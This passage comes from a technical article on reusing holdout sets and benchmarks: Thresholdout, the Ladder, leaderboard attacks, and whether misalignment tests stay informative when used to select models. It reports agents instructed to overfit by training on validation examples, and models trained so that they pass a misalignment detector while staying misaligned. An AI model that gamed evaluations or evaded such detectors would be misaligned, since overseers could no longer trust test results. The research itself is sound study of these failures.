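A detected overfit costs more. To keep that result the same, the fresh noise has to fall by 2/n, which costs another 1/(2σn), and releasing the noisy holdout average costs 1/(σn). Each overfit therefore costs 2/(σn) in total, and the whole interaction satisfies DP with

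ε = 2B/(σn), δ = 0,

however many questions the developer asks. In the example above, a holdout of 10,000 records gives ε = 0.2. This way of paying only for rare events is the sparse vector technique, which Dwork and colleagues took from earlier work on privacy. The link between DP and generalisation then keeps the holdout averages close to the population averages.

For k questions, an error of at most τ and a failure probability of β, their theorem sets T = 3τ/4 and σ = τ/(96 ln(4k/β)). It requires a holdout of the order of

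(ln(k/β)/τ²) · min{B, √(B · ln(ln(k/β)/τ))}.

The required holdout size n grows only logarithmically with the number of questions, so for a fixed budget of B detected overfits, the number of questions can be exponential in n. B itself can grow only to about n², because the holdout gives a noisy answer for each detected overfit, and by advanced composition the required n grows with √B. If all of a developer's questions overfit, the developer faces the general problem of adaptive analysis again.

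The constants in Thresholdout's theorem are large, so its guarantee has a practical advantage over fresh samples only when there are a huge number of questions and very few overfits. Suppose an analyst wants errors of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence and allows for ten overfits. For 10,000 questions, the theorem requires about 21 million holdout records, while a fresh sample for every question would take about 6.5 million in total. For a billion questions, the theorem requires about 39 million records, while fresh samples would take more than a trillion.

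### The synthetic experiment

Dwork and colleagues also tried the method with far less data, in a variant of Freedman's simulation. They generated 20,000 records, half for training and half for the holdout. Each record had 10,000 normally distributed attributes and a random label unrelated to any of them, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time on new records.

A simulated analyst calculated each attribute's correlation with the label in the training set and in the hidden test set. The analyst kept an attribute if its two correlations had the same sign and were both at least 0.01 in size, which is one standard deviation. The analyst then built a classifier from up to 500 of these attributes, choosing those with the strongest correlations in the training set.

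With an ordinary holdout, which returns exact averages, the classifier appeared to be just over 63% accurate, averaged over 100 runs (standard deviation 0.4 percentage points). The training set gave the same figure, so comparing the two would not have exposed the error. About 500 of the 10,000 attributes pass both checks by luck, and combining them inflates the measured accuracy, as in the coin-flip example.

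In KDnuggets' *Big Idea To Avoid Overfitting* (2015), co-author Vitaly Feldman reports that Thresholdout, with T = 0.04 and a tolerance of 0.01, gave an accuracy estimate close to 50%. Ignoring noise, the training and holdout correlations differ by more than 0.04 for only about 50 of the 10,000 attributes. For nearly all the others, Thresholdout returns the training correlation, so the choice of attributes hardly depends on the holdout. The resulting classifier is right on about 70% of the training set and 50% of the holdout. Because this gap is so wide, Thresholdout returns the holdout accuracy with noise added. For classifiers with fewer attributes, the gap can be below 0.04, and the reported accuracy can then be off by up to 0.04.

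In a second version, 20 of the attributes had a weak but real relation to the label. The analyst using Thresholdout still found a good classifier, so the protection did not hide a true pattern.

The theorem doesn't cover either run. *Guilt Free Data Reuse* explains that T and the tolerance were lower than the proof needs, and that the noise was Gaussian, for which the paper's guarantee doesn't hold. The experiment shows that, with 10,000 holdout records, Thresholdout can stop one common way of overfitting. It didn't include an analyst who tried to defeat the method.

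### Setting the threshold and spending the budget

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, in *The reusable holdout*, give the example of a threshold of 0.01 and noise with a standard deviation a quarter of that. Whether 0.01 is sensible depends on the size of the training and holdout sets. For a model with an accuracy near 50% and 10,000 records in each set, the two averages differ by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.007. Even without added noise, about 16% of questions that involve no overfitting would exceed a threshold of 0.01 and use up some of the budget. A threshold of 0.04 would almost never cause this, but it would also accept training averages that are wrong by nearly 0.04. Each set would need about 45,000 records for 0.01 to equal three standard deviations.

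Models that memorise their training data score close to 100% on it, so almost every question about them produces a large gap and uses up budget. Dwork and colleagues point out that the theorem holds for any source of candidate estimates, not just the training average. For example, a developer could take candidates from a second validation set and keep the holdout for checking them. They also describe a one-sided version that reacts only when the training result looks too good, which saves budget whenever that result is too pessimistic.

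Once the budget runs out, Thresholdout stops answering, and the developer needs a new holdout. Answering further questions with the training average would not work, because the developer could no longer tell which of those averages were wrong.

### Short transcripts without noise

SparseValidate accepts any yes/no question about the holdout, such as whether a model's accuracy falls below 80%, or whether an algorithm selects very different variables on the holdout than on the training set. It returns the exact answer, with no added noise. It stops after k questions, or sooner if B of them get the answer that should be rare, usually a failure.

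The guarantee comes from the counting argument for short transcripts. With at most B failures, there are at most about k^B possible transcripts. If a test would wrongly report a failure with probability p on fresh data, it does so with probability at most k^B · p on the reused test set. The earlier example of ten surprises among 10,000 answers is an instance of this. Its bound of 0.07 required only 10,000 records, while the theorem for Thresholdout requires millions for a weaker bound.

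However, SparseValidate's budget can grow only in proportion to n, while Thresholdout's can grow in proportion to n². SparseValidate also doesn't provide a corrected figure when a test fails. The developer can get one from a separate dataset, or the method can allow L possible answers instead of two, which multiplies the number of transcripts by up to L^B.

Thresholdout needs questions whose averages change little when one record changes, but SparseValidate places no such limit on its tests, so it provides validity without privacy.

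### The Generic Holdout's objection

Nakkiran and Błasiok object that Thresholdout uses up budget each time a hypothesis fits the exploration data by accident. A scientist exploring a large dataset may propose hundreds of poor hypotheses before finding a good one, and many of them will fit by accident. Nakkiran and Błasiok conclude that the reusable holdout "would quickly become unusable" for such work.

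Their Generic Holdout therefore charges for successes. The scientist explores one part of the data freely and submits hypotheses one at a time. The holdout's only reply is whether the hypothesis passed a test that the scientist specified, and the process ends after c hypotheses have passed. If each test has a false-positive rate of at most p, the probability of confirming any false hypothesis among k attempts is at most

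k^c · p.

For example, suppose the scientist tries up to 10,000 classifiers, stops after three have passed, and wants at most a 5% chance of any false discovery. Each test then needs a false-positive rate of 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. If the null hypothesis is that a classifier does no better than chance, and it passes when its holdout accuracy is at least 60%, about 1,530 records are enough. With c = 1, the formula is the ordinary Bonferroni correction for k hypotheses fixed in advance.

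The Generic Holdout uses the same mathematics as SparseValidate, which Nakkiran and Błasiok call "essentially the complement" of their method. SparseValidate suits a developer who expects nearly everything to pass, while the Generic Holdout suits one who expects nearly everything to fail.

Their objection holds for open-ended exploration, but not for every poor hypothesis. A classifier that does badly on both sets does not count against Thresholdout's limit, because the averages agree. Only a misleading training result counts, and a careful scientist can make those less common with a second validation set. Thresholdout also estimates the size of an effect. The Generic Holdout must not reveal even the p-value, since a scientist could combine many weak results into one that looks strong, as in the coin-flip example. Anyone who wants to publish a p-value needs another holdout for it.

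Nakkiran and Błasiok suggest that journals could run the scheme. Authors would give the journal a holdout set they had not looked at, and the journal would reply to each hypothesis with one bit.

### The Ladder

A competition host needs to report only the best score so far, which is easier than estimating the accuracy of every model. Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder algorithm for this easier task. The host fixes a step size η and keeps a current best error rate R. For each new submission, the host calculates its error rate on the hidden labels. If this is below R − η, the host rounds it to the nearest multiple of η, publishes it and makes it the new R. Otherwise, the host publishes the old R again.

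With a step of η = 0.01 and a best reported error rate of R = 0.20, a submission with an error rate of 0.194 gets the reply 0.20. One with 0.187 gets 0.19, and a later one with 0.183 also gets 0.19. A participant therefore cannot tell whether a failed submission was slightly better than the previous best or much worse. A real improvement smaller than the step also gets no credit.

Because error rates lie between 0 and 1, R can fall only about 1/η times. A list of when it fell, and to what value, determines the entire transcript. The same counting argument as before gives

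Pr[published best is wrong by more than a + η] ≤ exp(−2a²n + (1/η + 2) ln(4k/η) + 1)

for k submissions and any a > 0. With 10,000 labels and 10,000 submissions, the best choice of η guarantees an error of at most about 0.17 with 95% confidence. For a million submissions this rises only to 0.19. The bound is loose, but it grows very slowly, and it holds even for participants who try to cheat. It doesn't contradict the n² limit, which applies to methods that give an accurate answer to every question.

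The best step size is hard to know in advance, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets the step size automatically. A submission must beat the best so far by at least s/√n, where n is the number of test examples and s is the standard deviation, over those examples, of the difference between the two models' errors. For two models of similar accuracy that disagree on 10% of 4,000 examples, this is about half a percentage point. Blum and Hardt call this significance test "primarily heuristic" because it assumes that submissions do not depend on the test set.

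They tested this version against an attack that uses no machine learning. The attacker submits random labels many times, keeps the submissions that score better than chance and takes a majority vote among them. If the attacker saw exact scores for 1,000 submissions on 4,000 hidden labels, the vote would appear to be about 61% accurate. The Ladder reports so few scores that the attacker learns about only a handful of lucky submissions. In their experiment, the remaining bias was no larger than the luckiest of 1,000 random submissions would show on its own, about 2.6 percentage points.

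Blum and Hardt then replayed 1,785 real submissions from a photo-quality contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. Among the top ten, the Ladder swapped two places on the final ranking and reordered three on the public one. The differences were too small to be statistically significant. The contest's leaderboard had little overfitting, so the replay shows that the Ladder does little harm to such a leaderboard. The evidence that the Ladder prevents overfitting comes from the attack and the proof.

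The guarantee assumes that each team has one account. A participant with M accounts can learn from M separate ladders. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that a test set whose size is on the order of M divided by the cube of the error is then enough. Blum and Hardt's alternative runs one ladder for each rank on the leaderboard and works however many accounts a participant has.

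Later work changed what the Ladder reveals. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) added randomness and reduced the error from the order of n^(−1/3) to n^(−0.4). For 10,000 labels, that is a drop from 0.046 to 0.025 if constants are ignored. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) replaces the rounded score with a single bit. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) extends the idea to benchmarks with several criteria, where it protects less well.

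### Proved limits and actual errors

These theorems may require large samples because the methods are fragile or because the proofs are loose. Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, tested this with 5,000 records and a simulated analyst who tried to cause the largest possible error. When every answer had Gaussian noise, the best proved limit on the error was within 2.5 times the error the analyst achieved, even after 50,000 questions. For Thresholdout, the proved limit was much higher than the actual error, and the gap grew with the number of questions. Other attacks gave similar results. Thresholdout may therefore be much safer than anyone has proved, although a better attack could still cause larger errors.

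Rogers and colleagues built a successor, Guess and Check, that uses this difference. An analyst first makes a guess by any method, including Thresholdout, and gives it a margin of error. Guess and Check then uses the holdout to test whether the guess is right to within that margin. If it is, the analyst receives the guess unchanged; otherwise, the analyst receives a holdout average, rounded coarsely enough to limit what it reveals.

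The guarantee again comes from counting transcripts, and it holds even if the guessing method has no guarantee of its own. Nobody has to set the number of questions or failures in advance. Each failure makes later guesses harder to confirm, and the process ends when the holdout is too small for the margin the analyst requests. In one simulated analysis, the method gave useful margins at sample sizes where the worst-case theorems did worse than splitting the data.

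## Do benchmarks mislead in practice when they are reused?

Machine-learning researchers have reused a few popular test sets for years, mostly without Thresholdout, the Ladder or any similar protection. The majority-vote attack shows that this can in theory cause severe overfitting, but studies of real benchmarks have found far less harm, at least where developers were trying to improve a single score. The risk is greater when a leaderboard reports many scores and someone sets out to exploit them.

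### New test sets for old benchmarks

For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-classification benchmarks that researchers had used intensively for almost ten years. They collected new images from the original sources and repeated the original labelling process as closely as they could. Models' accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet images.

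The pattern of accuracy losses on the new test sets doesn't fit the obvious explanation, overfitting from reuse. Researchers had developed the later models with more feedback from the old test sets, so if overfitting were the cause, those models should have lost the most accuracy. Instead, the best models generally lost the least, and the ranking barely changed. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set went with about 1.7 extra points on the new one for CIFAR-10, and 1.1 for ImageNet.

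Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. To illustrate how this could produce such a regular pattern, they give each image a difficulty and each AI model a skill. A model's accuracy is then

Φ((skill − average difficulty) / √(1 + variance of difficulty)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, the quantity inside Φ falls by the same amount for every model. A fall of 0.45 would turn accuracies of 98.4%, 93.5% and 85.6% into 95.5%, 85.6% and 73.0%. Three of the CIFAR-10 models had those original accuracies, and on the new images they scored 95.5%, 85.2% and 73.1%.

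Small choices in building a test set can cause a shift of this size. For ImageNet, paid workers had marked which photographs showed a given object. When Recht and colleagues built a new test set from the photographs that the most workers had marked, average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original test set. When they instead matched the original's rate of agreement among workers, average accuracy was 12 points lower.

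This study could not rule out that reuse had inflated every model's score by about the same amount. Testing for that requires fresh data from exactly the same source, which Kaggle competitions provide. Kaggle usually splits a hidden test set at random into a public part and a private part. Participants see their scores on the public part during the contest, and their scores on the private part determine the final ranking.

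*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. It focused on the 34 scored by accuracy. In all but one of these, private scores rose in step with public scores. Even among the top 10% of submissions, which participants had probably adapted most to the public test data, any overfitting typically inflated public accuracy by less than one percentage point.

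There was still some sign of overfitting. Roelofs and colleagues calculated how far apart a submission's two scores would be if its mistakes had fallen at random into the two parts of the test set. In the largest competitions the gaps were often wider than that, especially for the top submissions. But with 100,000 or more test examples, even a tiny gap is statistically detectable. They also treated each submission as having its own random split, although all the submissions to a competition shared one.

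Most of the competitions with large gaps had unusual test data. One had only 90 examples in the public part of its test set. Another used about 4,000 brain recordings from seven people, and its organisers had not split them at random. Such a test set behaves like a much smaller one, as it would if it contained near-duplicate records.

### Tuning on the test set on purpose

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect directly by tuning models on the test set, which textbooks forbid. They trained 36,000 models on two image benchmarks and three language benchmarks, with eight model designs for each. In every run they tried 30 random combinations of hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that a developer chooses before training. They compared the combination that did best on the test set with the one that did best on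 a separate validation set.

Tuning on the test set instead of the validation set raised the reported accuracy by an average of 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.8 points on RTE, a small language benchmark. For 35 of the 40 combinations of design and benchmark, the gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. Comparisons suffered little when Fregonara and colleagues tuned all eight designs on the test set. The average ranking changed only twice, each time because two adjacent designs with nearly equal scores swapped places. But when they tuned one design on the test set and its rivals on the validation set, that design moved up at least one place in 18 of the 40 cases.

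However, random search is a weak test of adaptive reuse because it does not use earlier scores to decide what to try next. Each run amounts to picking the best of 30 models fixed in advance. Methods that learn from earlier scores could overfit more. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) reanalysed a large collection of tuning runs and found no overfitting of this kind in about 60% of them. In the rest it was usually mild, but sometimes led to settings worse than the defaults.

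### Can a short prompt carry the result?

Several explanations fit these findings. Blum and Hardt suggested that researchers already behave rather like the Ladder, because they mostly respond to clear improvements on the previous best. Models also tend to make the same mistakes, so researchers are effectively choosing among fewer distinct models than were submitted.

In *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, Arora and Zhang (2021) asked instead how long a description an expert would need to rebuild a model, if the expert knew the field but nothing that researchers had learned from the benchmark. If a short description is enough, the model can't depend on many quirks of the test set, by the same counting argument as for short transcripts.

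Bertran and colleagues tested this idea with AI agents, which, unlike human researchers, can start again without any memory of earlier work. Copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus played three roles:

1. An explorer edited training code, trained models and received each model's score on a validation set, for up to several hundred rounds.
2. A compressor read the explorer's records and described its strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens, which are words or parts of words.
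3. A reproducer received only this prompt and the training data, and built a model from them.

The eight tasks were predicting income from census data, classifying synthetic gene data, sentiment analysis, CIFAR-10, ImageNet, image generation, language modelling and training a reward model. Another holdout, hidden from all the agents, measured how well the models did on new data.

The explorers' validation scores stayed close to their holdout scores on all eight tasks. The compressor wrote prompts for the 41 points at which an explorer had reached a new best score. With both prompt lengths, the reproducer came within 5% of the explorer's score or beat it at 38 of these points. The three misses were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. One language-modelling strategy involved about 30 choices that differed from the defaults, yet it could be reproduced from a 16-token prompt, though not from an 8-token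 one. Reproducers given a blank prompt did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the prompts carried useful information.

The prompts are short, but not short enough for their length alone to give a strong guarantee. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples, counting all possible 32-token prompts gives an error margin of about 20 percentage points. Most of those prompts are gibberish that no compressor would write, so the real information content is much lower, but nobody has yet worked out how to measure it. The margin also applies only to the reproducer's model. To get a guarantee for the explorer's own model, Bertran and colleagues limited what the explorer could learn.

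### One bit per model

In a second set of runs, the explorer received only one bit per model, indicating whether the model had beaten the best so far. This version of the Ladder needs no rounding or noise, but it requires setting the maximum number of queries, T, and of improvements, K, before the run starts.

The guarantee follows from counting the possible replies:

1. The first model always counts as an improvement, because there is nothing to beat.
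2. The explorer's model at improvement j depends on the validation set only through the positions of the first j improvements. The first position is known, so the other j − 1 can fall anywhere among the remaining T − 1 queries. The number of possible patterns is therefore N = C(T − 1, j − 1), the number of ways to choose j − 1 items from T − 1.
3. Each pattern of replies leads the explorer to one model, whatever the validation set contains. As with other short transcripts, Hoeffding's inequality therefore covers all N models at once. If n is the number of validation examples, β is the total failure probability and each of the K improvements gets an equal share β/K, the margin at improvement j is

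τ = √(ln(2NK/β) / (2n)).

Bertran and colleagues allowed 50 queries and 7 improvements. The margins below are for 5,000 validation examples and 95% confidence for the whole run.

| Improvement | Possible patterns | Error margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2.4 points |
| 2nd | 49 | 3.1 points |
| 4th | 18,424 | 3.9 points |
| 7th | 13,983,816 | 4.7 points |

A single model chosen in advance would have a margin of 1.9 points. Without the limit on improvements, the margin after 50 yes/no replies would be 6.1 points. If the explorer received exact accuracies, each reply could be any of 5,001 values, and the same counting would give a margin of about 21 points.

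For classification tasks, a sharper inequality than Hoeffding's gives a narrower margin of error when accuracy is far from 50%. The final CIFAR-10 model was 94% accurate on the validation set, with an interval from 2.5 points below to 2.0 points above. Across the five classification tasks, validation and holdout accuracy differed by at most 1.9 points, well inside the proved limits. If the intervals of an early and a late model do not overlap, the late model is better on both the validation set and new data.

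On all eight tasks, explorers with one-bit feedback did as well on the holdout as explorers that saw full scores, or slightly better. Bertran and colleagues think this is because the explorers often chose between very different strategies, whose effects were large enough for a yes-or-no answer to be informative.

The proof holds only if the explorer gets information about the validation set solely through these replies. Seven of the eight datasets are public, so some of the validation examples may have been in Claude's training data. The poor results with very short prompts suggest that Claude wasn't simply recalling good solutions, but they don't rule out some memorisation.

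### Agents that overfit on purpose

If a high score comes from quirks of the validation set, a reproducer with a short prompt should not be able to match it. To check this, Bertran and colleagues told explorers to maximise validation performance by any means and let them read the validation examples. On some tasks they also made overfitting easier by using wrong labels or smaller validation sets, such as 200 CIFAR-10 images instead of 5,000.

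The validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score at 38 of 102 checkpoints. The reproducers, now with 128-token prompts, fell more than 5% short of the explorer at all 38, a sensitivity of 100%. They also fell short by that much at 6 of the other 64 checkpoints, so the specificity was 91%.

These agents overfitted by training on the validation examples, which is more like seeing leaked test questions than gradually overfitting through scores. The experiment shows that compression can expose that kind of cheating, but not whether it would also catch gradual overfitting, because the explorers that received only scores did not overfit.

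### When there are many ways to be best

All these agents were trying to improve a single score, but many language model benchmarks report results on several tasks, which readers weight differently. Allouah and Duchi studied a leaderboard with d criteria. After each submission, a user chooses how to weight the criteria, and the leaderboard reports the best weighted score so far.

If the number of criteria and the accuracy are fixed, the required test set size grows only with log k, where k is the number of submissions. Once there are about log k criteria, it grows with √k, as in general adaptive analysis. From 10,000 to a million submissions, log k rises by half, while √k rises tenfold.

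The reason is that more models can become the best in turn. Allouah and Duchi define frontier capacity as the length of the longest sequence of models in which each new model beats all earlier ones by a fixed margin under some allowed weighting of the criteria. Their example has two criteria, scored by error, so lower is better.

| Model, in order of submission | Errors on the two criteria | Weighted error, equal weights | Weighted error, second criterion only |
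|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Under equal weights, B beats A by 0.1 and C is no better than A. But when only the second criterion counts, C beats both earlier models by at least 0.3. Each of the three can therefore be best in turn, by at least 0.1.

With a single score between 0 and 1, at most 11 models can successively beat the record by 0.1. If users may look at only one criterion at a time, ten criteria allow 101 such models. If users may combine the criteria in any proportion, the number of models can grow exponentially with the number of criteria. In one simulation, 36 criteria were enough for 4,096 models to each rank best in turn.

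This defeats the Ladder's protection, which relies on most submissions not setting a record. If every submission is best under some weighting, the leaderboard must report a new value each time. An attacker can prepare a sequence of models with known scores and add to each a small component that depends on a question about the hidden data. Subtracting the known part of the reported score gives the answer to the question. The attacker can therefore get answers to arbitrary adaptive questions, and the general limit of about n² questions applies.

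Publishing only the winner's name does not avoid the problem. The attacker can submit two models that differ only in this small component, which holds the unknown answer in one model and a chosen number in the other. The winner's name shows which value is larger, and repeating the comparison with new numbers narrows down the answer.

### The Frontier Ladder

Allouah and Duchi also designed a differentially private leaderboard for several criteria, in which the unit is one test example. It extends the noisy version of the Ladder that Hardt proposed for a single score. The Frontier Ladder keeps a list of score profiles, each with one noisy score per criterion, and handles a new model as follows:

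1. It calculates the most by which the new model would beat the list under any allowed weighting.
2. It compares this improvement with a threshold, using the same sparse vector technique as Thresholdout.
3. If the improvement is too small, the list stays as it is. Otherwise, the algorithm adds Gaussian noise to the model's score on each criterion and puts the result on the list.
4. It reports the best value on the list under the weighting that the user requested.

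Checking only the requested weighting would not be enough. Suppose the list contains a model with an error of 0 on the first criterion and 1 on the second, and a new model has the reverse. The new model looks useless to a user who cares only about the first criterion, but it is perfect for the next user, who cares only about the second.

Frontier capacity limits how often the list can grow, and therefore the privacy loss. By advanced composition, the required test set size grows with the square root of the capacity, apart from smaller factors. With many criteria, the capacity can be so large that the method has no advantage over adding noise to every answer. A host can reduce the capacity by allowing fewer weightings, but then some users can't make the comparison they need.

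### Attacks on four language-model benchmarks

To see whether this matters at realistic sizes, Allouah and Duchi attacked archived results from four benchmarks. For each, they chose two strong language models with different weaknesses. They then built thousands of routers, which send each question to one of the two models, in this case at random. Both models' results were already in the archives, so scoring a router required no new model runs.

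The attacker submitted the routers under two kinds of feedback. When the leaderboard used a single score, it revealed a result only if a router set an overall record. When it used several criteria, it revealed a router's score on every task unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all tasks and better on at least one. The attacker kept the routers that looked good and submitted a final router that followed their majority vote on each question.

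Allouah and Duchi ran the attack 250 times on each benchmark, each time randomly splitting the questions into a reused test set and a holdout. A false winner is a final router that ranks first, ahead of the real models, on the reused questions but not on the holdout.

| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused questions | False winners, several criteria | False winners, single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
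| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | | | 95.2% | 48.5% |

No final router came first on the holdout in any trial. The effect of the extra feedback was clearest on HELM Lite, where the leaderboard revealed the scores of about 13,000 of the 32,765 random routers with several criteria, but almost none with a single score. On LiveBench, the attack often succeeded even with a single score, probably in part because the reused set had only 204 questions.

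Requiring a minimum margin of improvement lowers the false-winner rate, but the rate stays higher with several criteria than with one. On HELM Capabilities, with a margin of half a percentage point, it was 67% with several criteria and 8% with a single score. Larger margins reduced the rate further, but they can also hide real progress.

The experiment shows what a determined attacker could do, but few developers submit 32,768 random combinations of two existing models. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development. Finding out would require tracing which comparisons influenced later models and retesting those models on fresh questions. The reassuring studies of ImageNet and Kaggle can't answer this question, because researchers there mostly tried to improve a single score.

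### Leaked questions and invalid tests

A benchmark can mislead even without overfitting through feedback. Its questions can leak into a model's training data, or it can measure something other than what its users care about. Testing models on new questions from the same source helps to tell these problems apart.

| Problem | Does the high score disappear on fresh questions from the same source? | Can noisy or limited feedback prevent it? |
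|---|---|---|
| Overfitting through feedback | Yes | Yes |
| Leaked test questions | Yes | No |
| An invalid test | No | No |

Differential privacy can't help if the model has already seen the questions, because its proof assumes that the released answers are the only link between the model and the test set. In *CapBencher*, Ishida, Lodkaew and Yamane (2026) propose a way to detect this problem, though not to prevent it. They deliberately limit the best accuracy that a model can legitimately reach, so a score well above the limit suggests that the answers leaked or that someone gamed the test. Suppose each of 1,000 questions has two correct answers and the answer key accepts only one of them, chosen at random. A model with no information about the key has an expected score of at most 50%, and its chance of reaching 60% is less than one in a billion.

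An invalid test is harder to detect because its results hold up on new data of the same kind. The 14-point range in the ImageNet replication came entirely from how Recht and colleagues selected correctly labelled photographs. A guarantee that a score holds for one such selection is little evidence that it holds for the others. Roelofs and colleagues concluded from the Kaggle data that differences between the test data and later data may be a more pressing problem than reuse.

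Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users vote for the better of two models' answers, has had more than one of these problems. Singh, Nan and colleagues (*The Leaderboard Illusion*, 2025) found that the leaderboard let a few companies test several private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores had independent random errors, the highest score would be about two standard errors too high on average. This is overfitting through feedback, and new votes on the chosen version would correct the error.

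The companies also received very unequal shares of the Arena's data. Singh and colleagues estimate that the top two each got about a fifth, while 83 open-weight models together got about 30%. Training on Arena data raised performance on a related test by up to 112% in relative terms. New votes would not correct that advantage, because a model trained this way really has become better at pleasing Arena voters. Whether it has also become more useful to anyone else is a question about the test's validity.

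### What public leaderboards do instead

No major public leaderboard for language models appears to use Thresholdout, the Ladder or any other mechanism with a proven bound on overfitting through feedback. LiveBench regularly replaces its questions, which addresses leaks and limits how long anyone can adapt to the same test. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, keeps its leaderboard questions private. This makes leaks less likely, but Ishida and colleagues point out that participants can still overfit through repeated submissions.

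The one-bit experiments suggest that developers could accept much less feedback without building worse models. But readers also use public leaderboards to learn how good each model is and at what. A host could serve both groups by giving developers one-bit replies during development and publishing detailed scores from a separate test set that it uses only once.

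## Does a test for misalignment stay informative when it is used to choose between models?

Developers also use tests to decide whether a model is safe to release. A misalignment test checks for signs that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, for example by deceiving its users. In a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, Matt MacDermott argued that such a test stays useful if developers discard the models that fail and train new ones, but may become uninformative if they train a model to pass it.

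### Discarding a model or training it to pass

In MacDermott's example, a developer has a list of training ideas, of which 10% produce an aligned model, one that does what its developers intend. The test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. The developer picks an idea at random, trains a model and tests it. If the model fails, the developer throws it away and picks again. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a passing model is aligned are

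odds before the test × Pr[pass | aligned] / Pr[pass | misaligned] = (1/9) × (0.9/0.1) = 1,

which is a probability of 50%. Out of 100 models, 18 pass and 9 of those are aligned. The developer has to train 1/0.18 models, or about 5.6, to get one that passes. That is an average, and a developer who can afford only two training runs has a 67% chance that both models fail.

Now suppose the developer changes the training objective to penalise failing the test. MacDermott assumes that the test is easy to circumvent, meaning that for every misaligned model that fails, slightly different parameters would give a model that is just as misaligned but passes. Training would then probably move the model to those parameters. If every model passes, the ratio in the formula is 1 and the chance of alignment stays at 10%. MacDermott presents this 10% as a judgement about how training behaves, unlike the 50%,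 which follows from the assumptions.

In the post's analogy, two people each want to give £1,000,000 to a French speaker. One stops passers-by and asks them to translate a sentence. The other puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, and pays someone who looked up the translation on the way.

The post also concedes that selection helps little when few ideas work. If only 1% of ideas work and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, passing raises a model's odds of being aligned from 1:99 to 2:99, which is about a 2% chance.

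### When the draws are not independent

The calculation assumes that each idea has an independent 10% chance of working. But the ideas come from the same research community and rest on similar assumptions, so they may succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. A model that passes at the first attempt is then aligned with a probability of 50%. For a model that passes after one earlier model has failed, the probability is only 10%, and after two failures it is about 1%. A developer who keeps trying ideas until a model passes ends up with an aligned model 10% of the time, the same as without a test. Selection therefore helps only when some ideas work and others don't, and each failure is also evidence about the remaining ideas.

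MacDermott acknowledges that developers also normally use earlier results, including failures, to choose what to try next. This makes them adaptive analysts of the test. In the analogy, rejected passers-by would tell the people behind them which sentence to prepare.

How much this matters depends on what the developer changes. Of the 100 models, 82 fail the test, and 81 of those are misaligned. Suppose the developer adjusts each failing model until it passes. If the adjustments affect only the test result, all 100 models pass and 10 are aligned, the same outcome as training against the test. If the adjustments fix the misalignment in a share r of the 81, then 10 + 81r of the 100 are aligned. Repairing the failing models gives a higher proportion of aligned models than discarding them only if r is above about one half.

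### Limiting what the developer learns about the test cases

Developers who learn from failures risk fitting their models to the particular cases in the test. Reporting only a pass or a fail limits this, because each result gives them just one bit of information. This is the counting argument behind SparseValidate, the yes/no method of Dwork and colleagues.

Discarding models until one passes reveals even less than one bit per test. The developer trains another model only after a failure, so every earlier model must have failed before each new attempt. With a limit of 20 attempts, at most 20 different models could be tested across all possible test results, however the developer responds to the failures.

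Suppose the test has n = 1,000 cases, drawn independently from the situations of interest, and a model passes only if it misbehaves in none of them. A model that misbehaves in a share p of such situations passes with probability (1 − p)^n. If N models could be given the test, the chance that at least one model with a misbehaviour rate of p or more passes is at most N(1 − p)^n. Setting this bound to 5% and solving for p gives a rate that, with at least 95% confidence, every passing model is below.

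| What the developer receives | Models that could face the test | Highest rate after a pass, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| One result, for one model | 1 | 0.3% |
| Pass or fail, up to 20 times, stopping at the first pass | 20 | 0.6% |
| Pass or fail, 20 times, continuing after a pass | about a million | 1.7% |
| The exact number of failed cases, 20 times | about 10^57 | 12.6% |

A developer might keep testing after a pass to look for a safe model that is also more capable. The developer can study the failed models with other tools between attempts, as long as the test itself returns only these replies. Reading the transcripts of failed cases would break this condition, although many developers would want to read them to find out what went wrong.

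None of these replies is differentially private, since a single case can turn a pass into a fail. To also hide whether any particular case was in the test, a developer could add noise to the number of failed cases before comparing it with a threshold, as Thresholdout does.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, apply the same counting to AI agents that repeatedly modify themselves. Their procedure, REUSE, compares each proposed version with the current one on a fixed set of tasks and returns only the decision whether to adopt it. Let M be the number of tasks on which exactly one version succeeds, and n₊ the number of those that the new version wins. If the new version is no better, the chance of a result this good is at most

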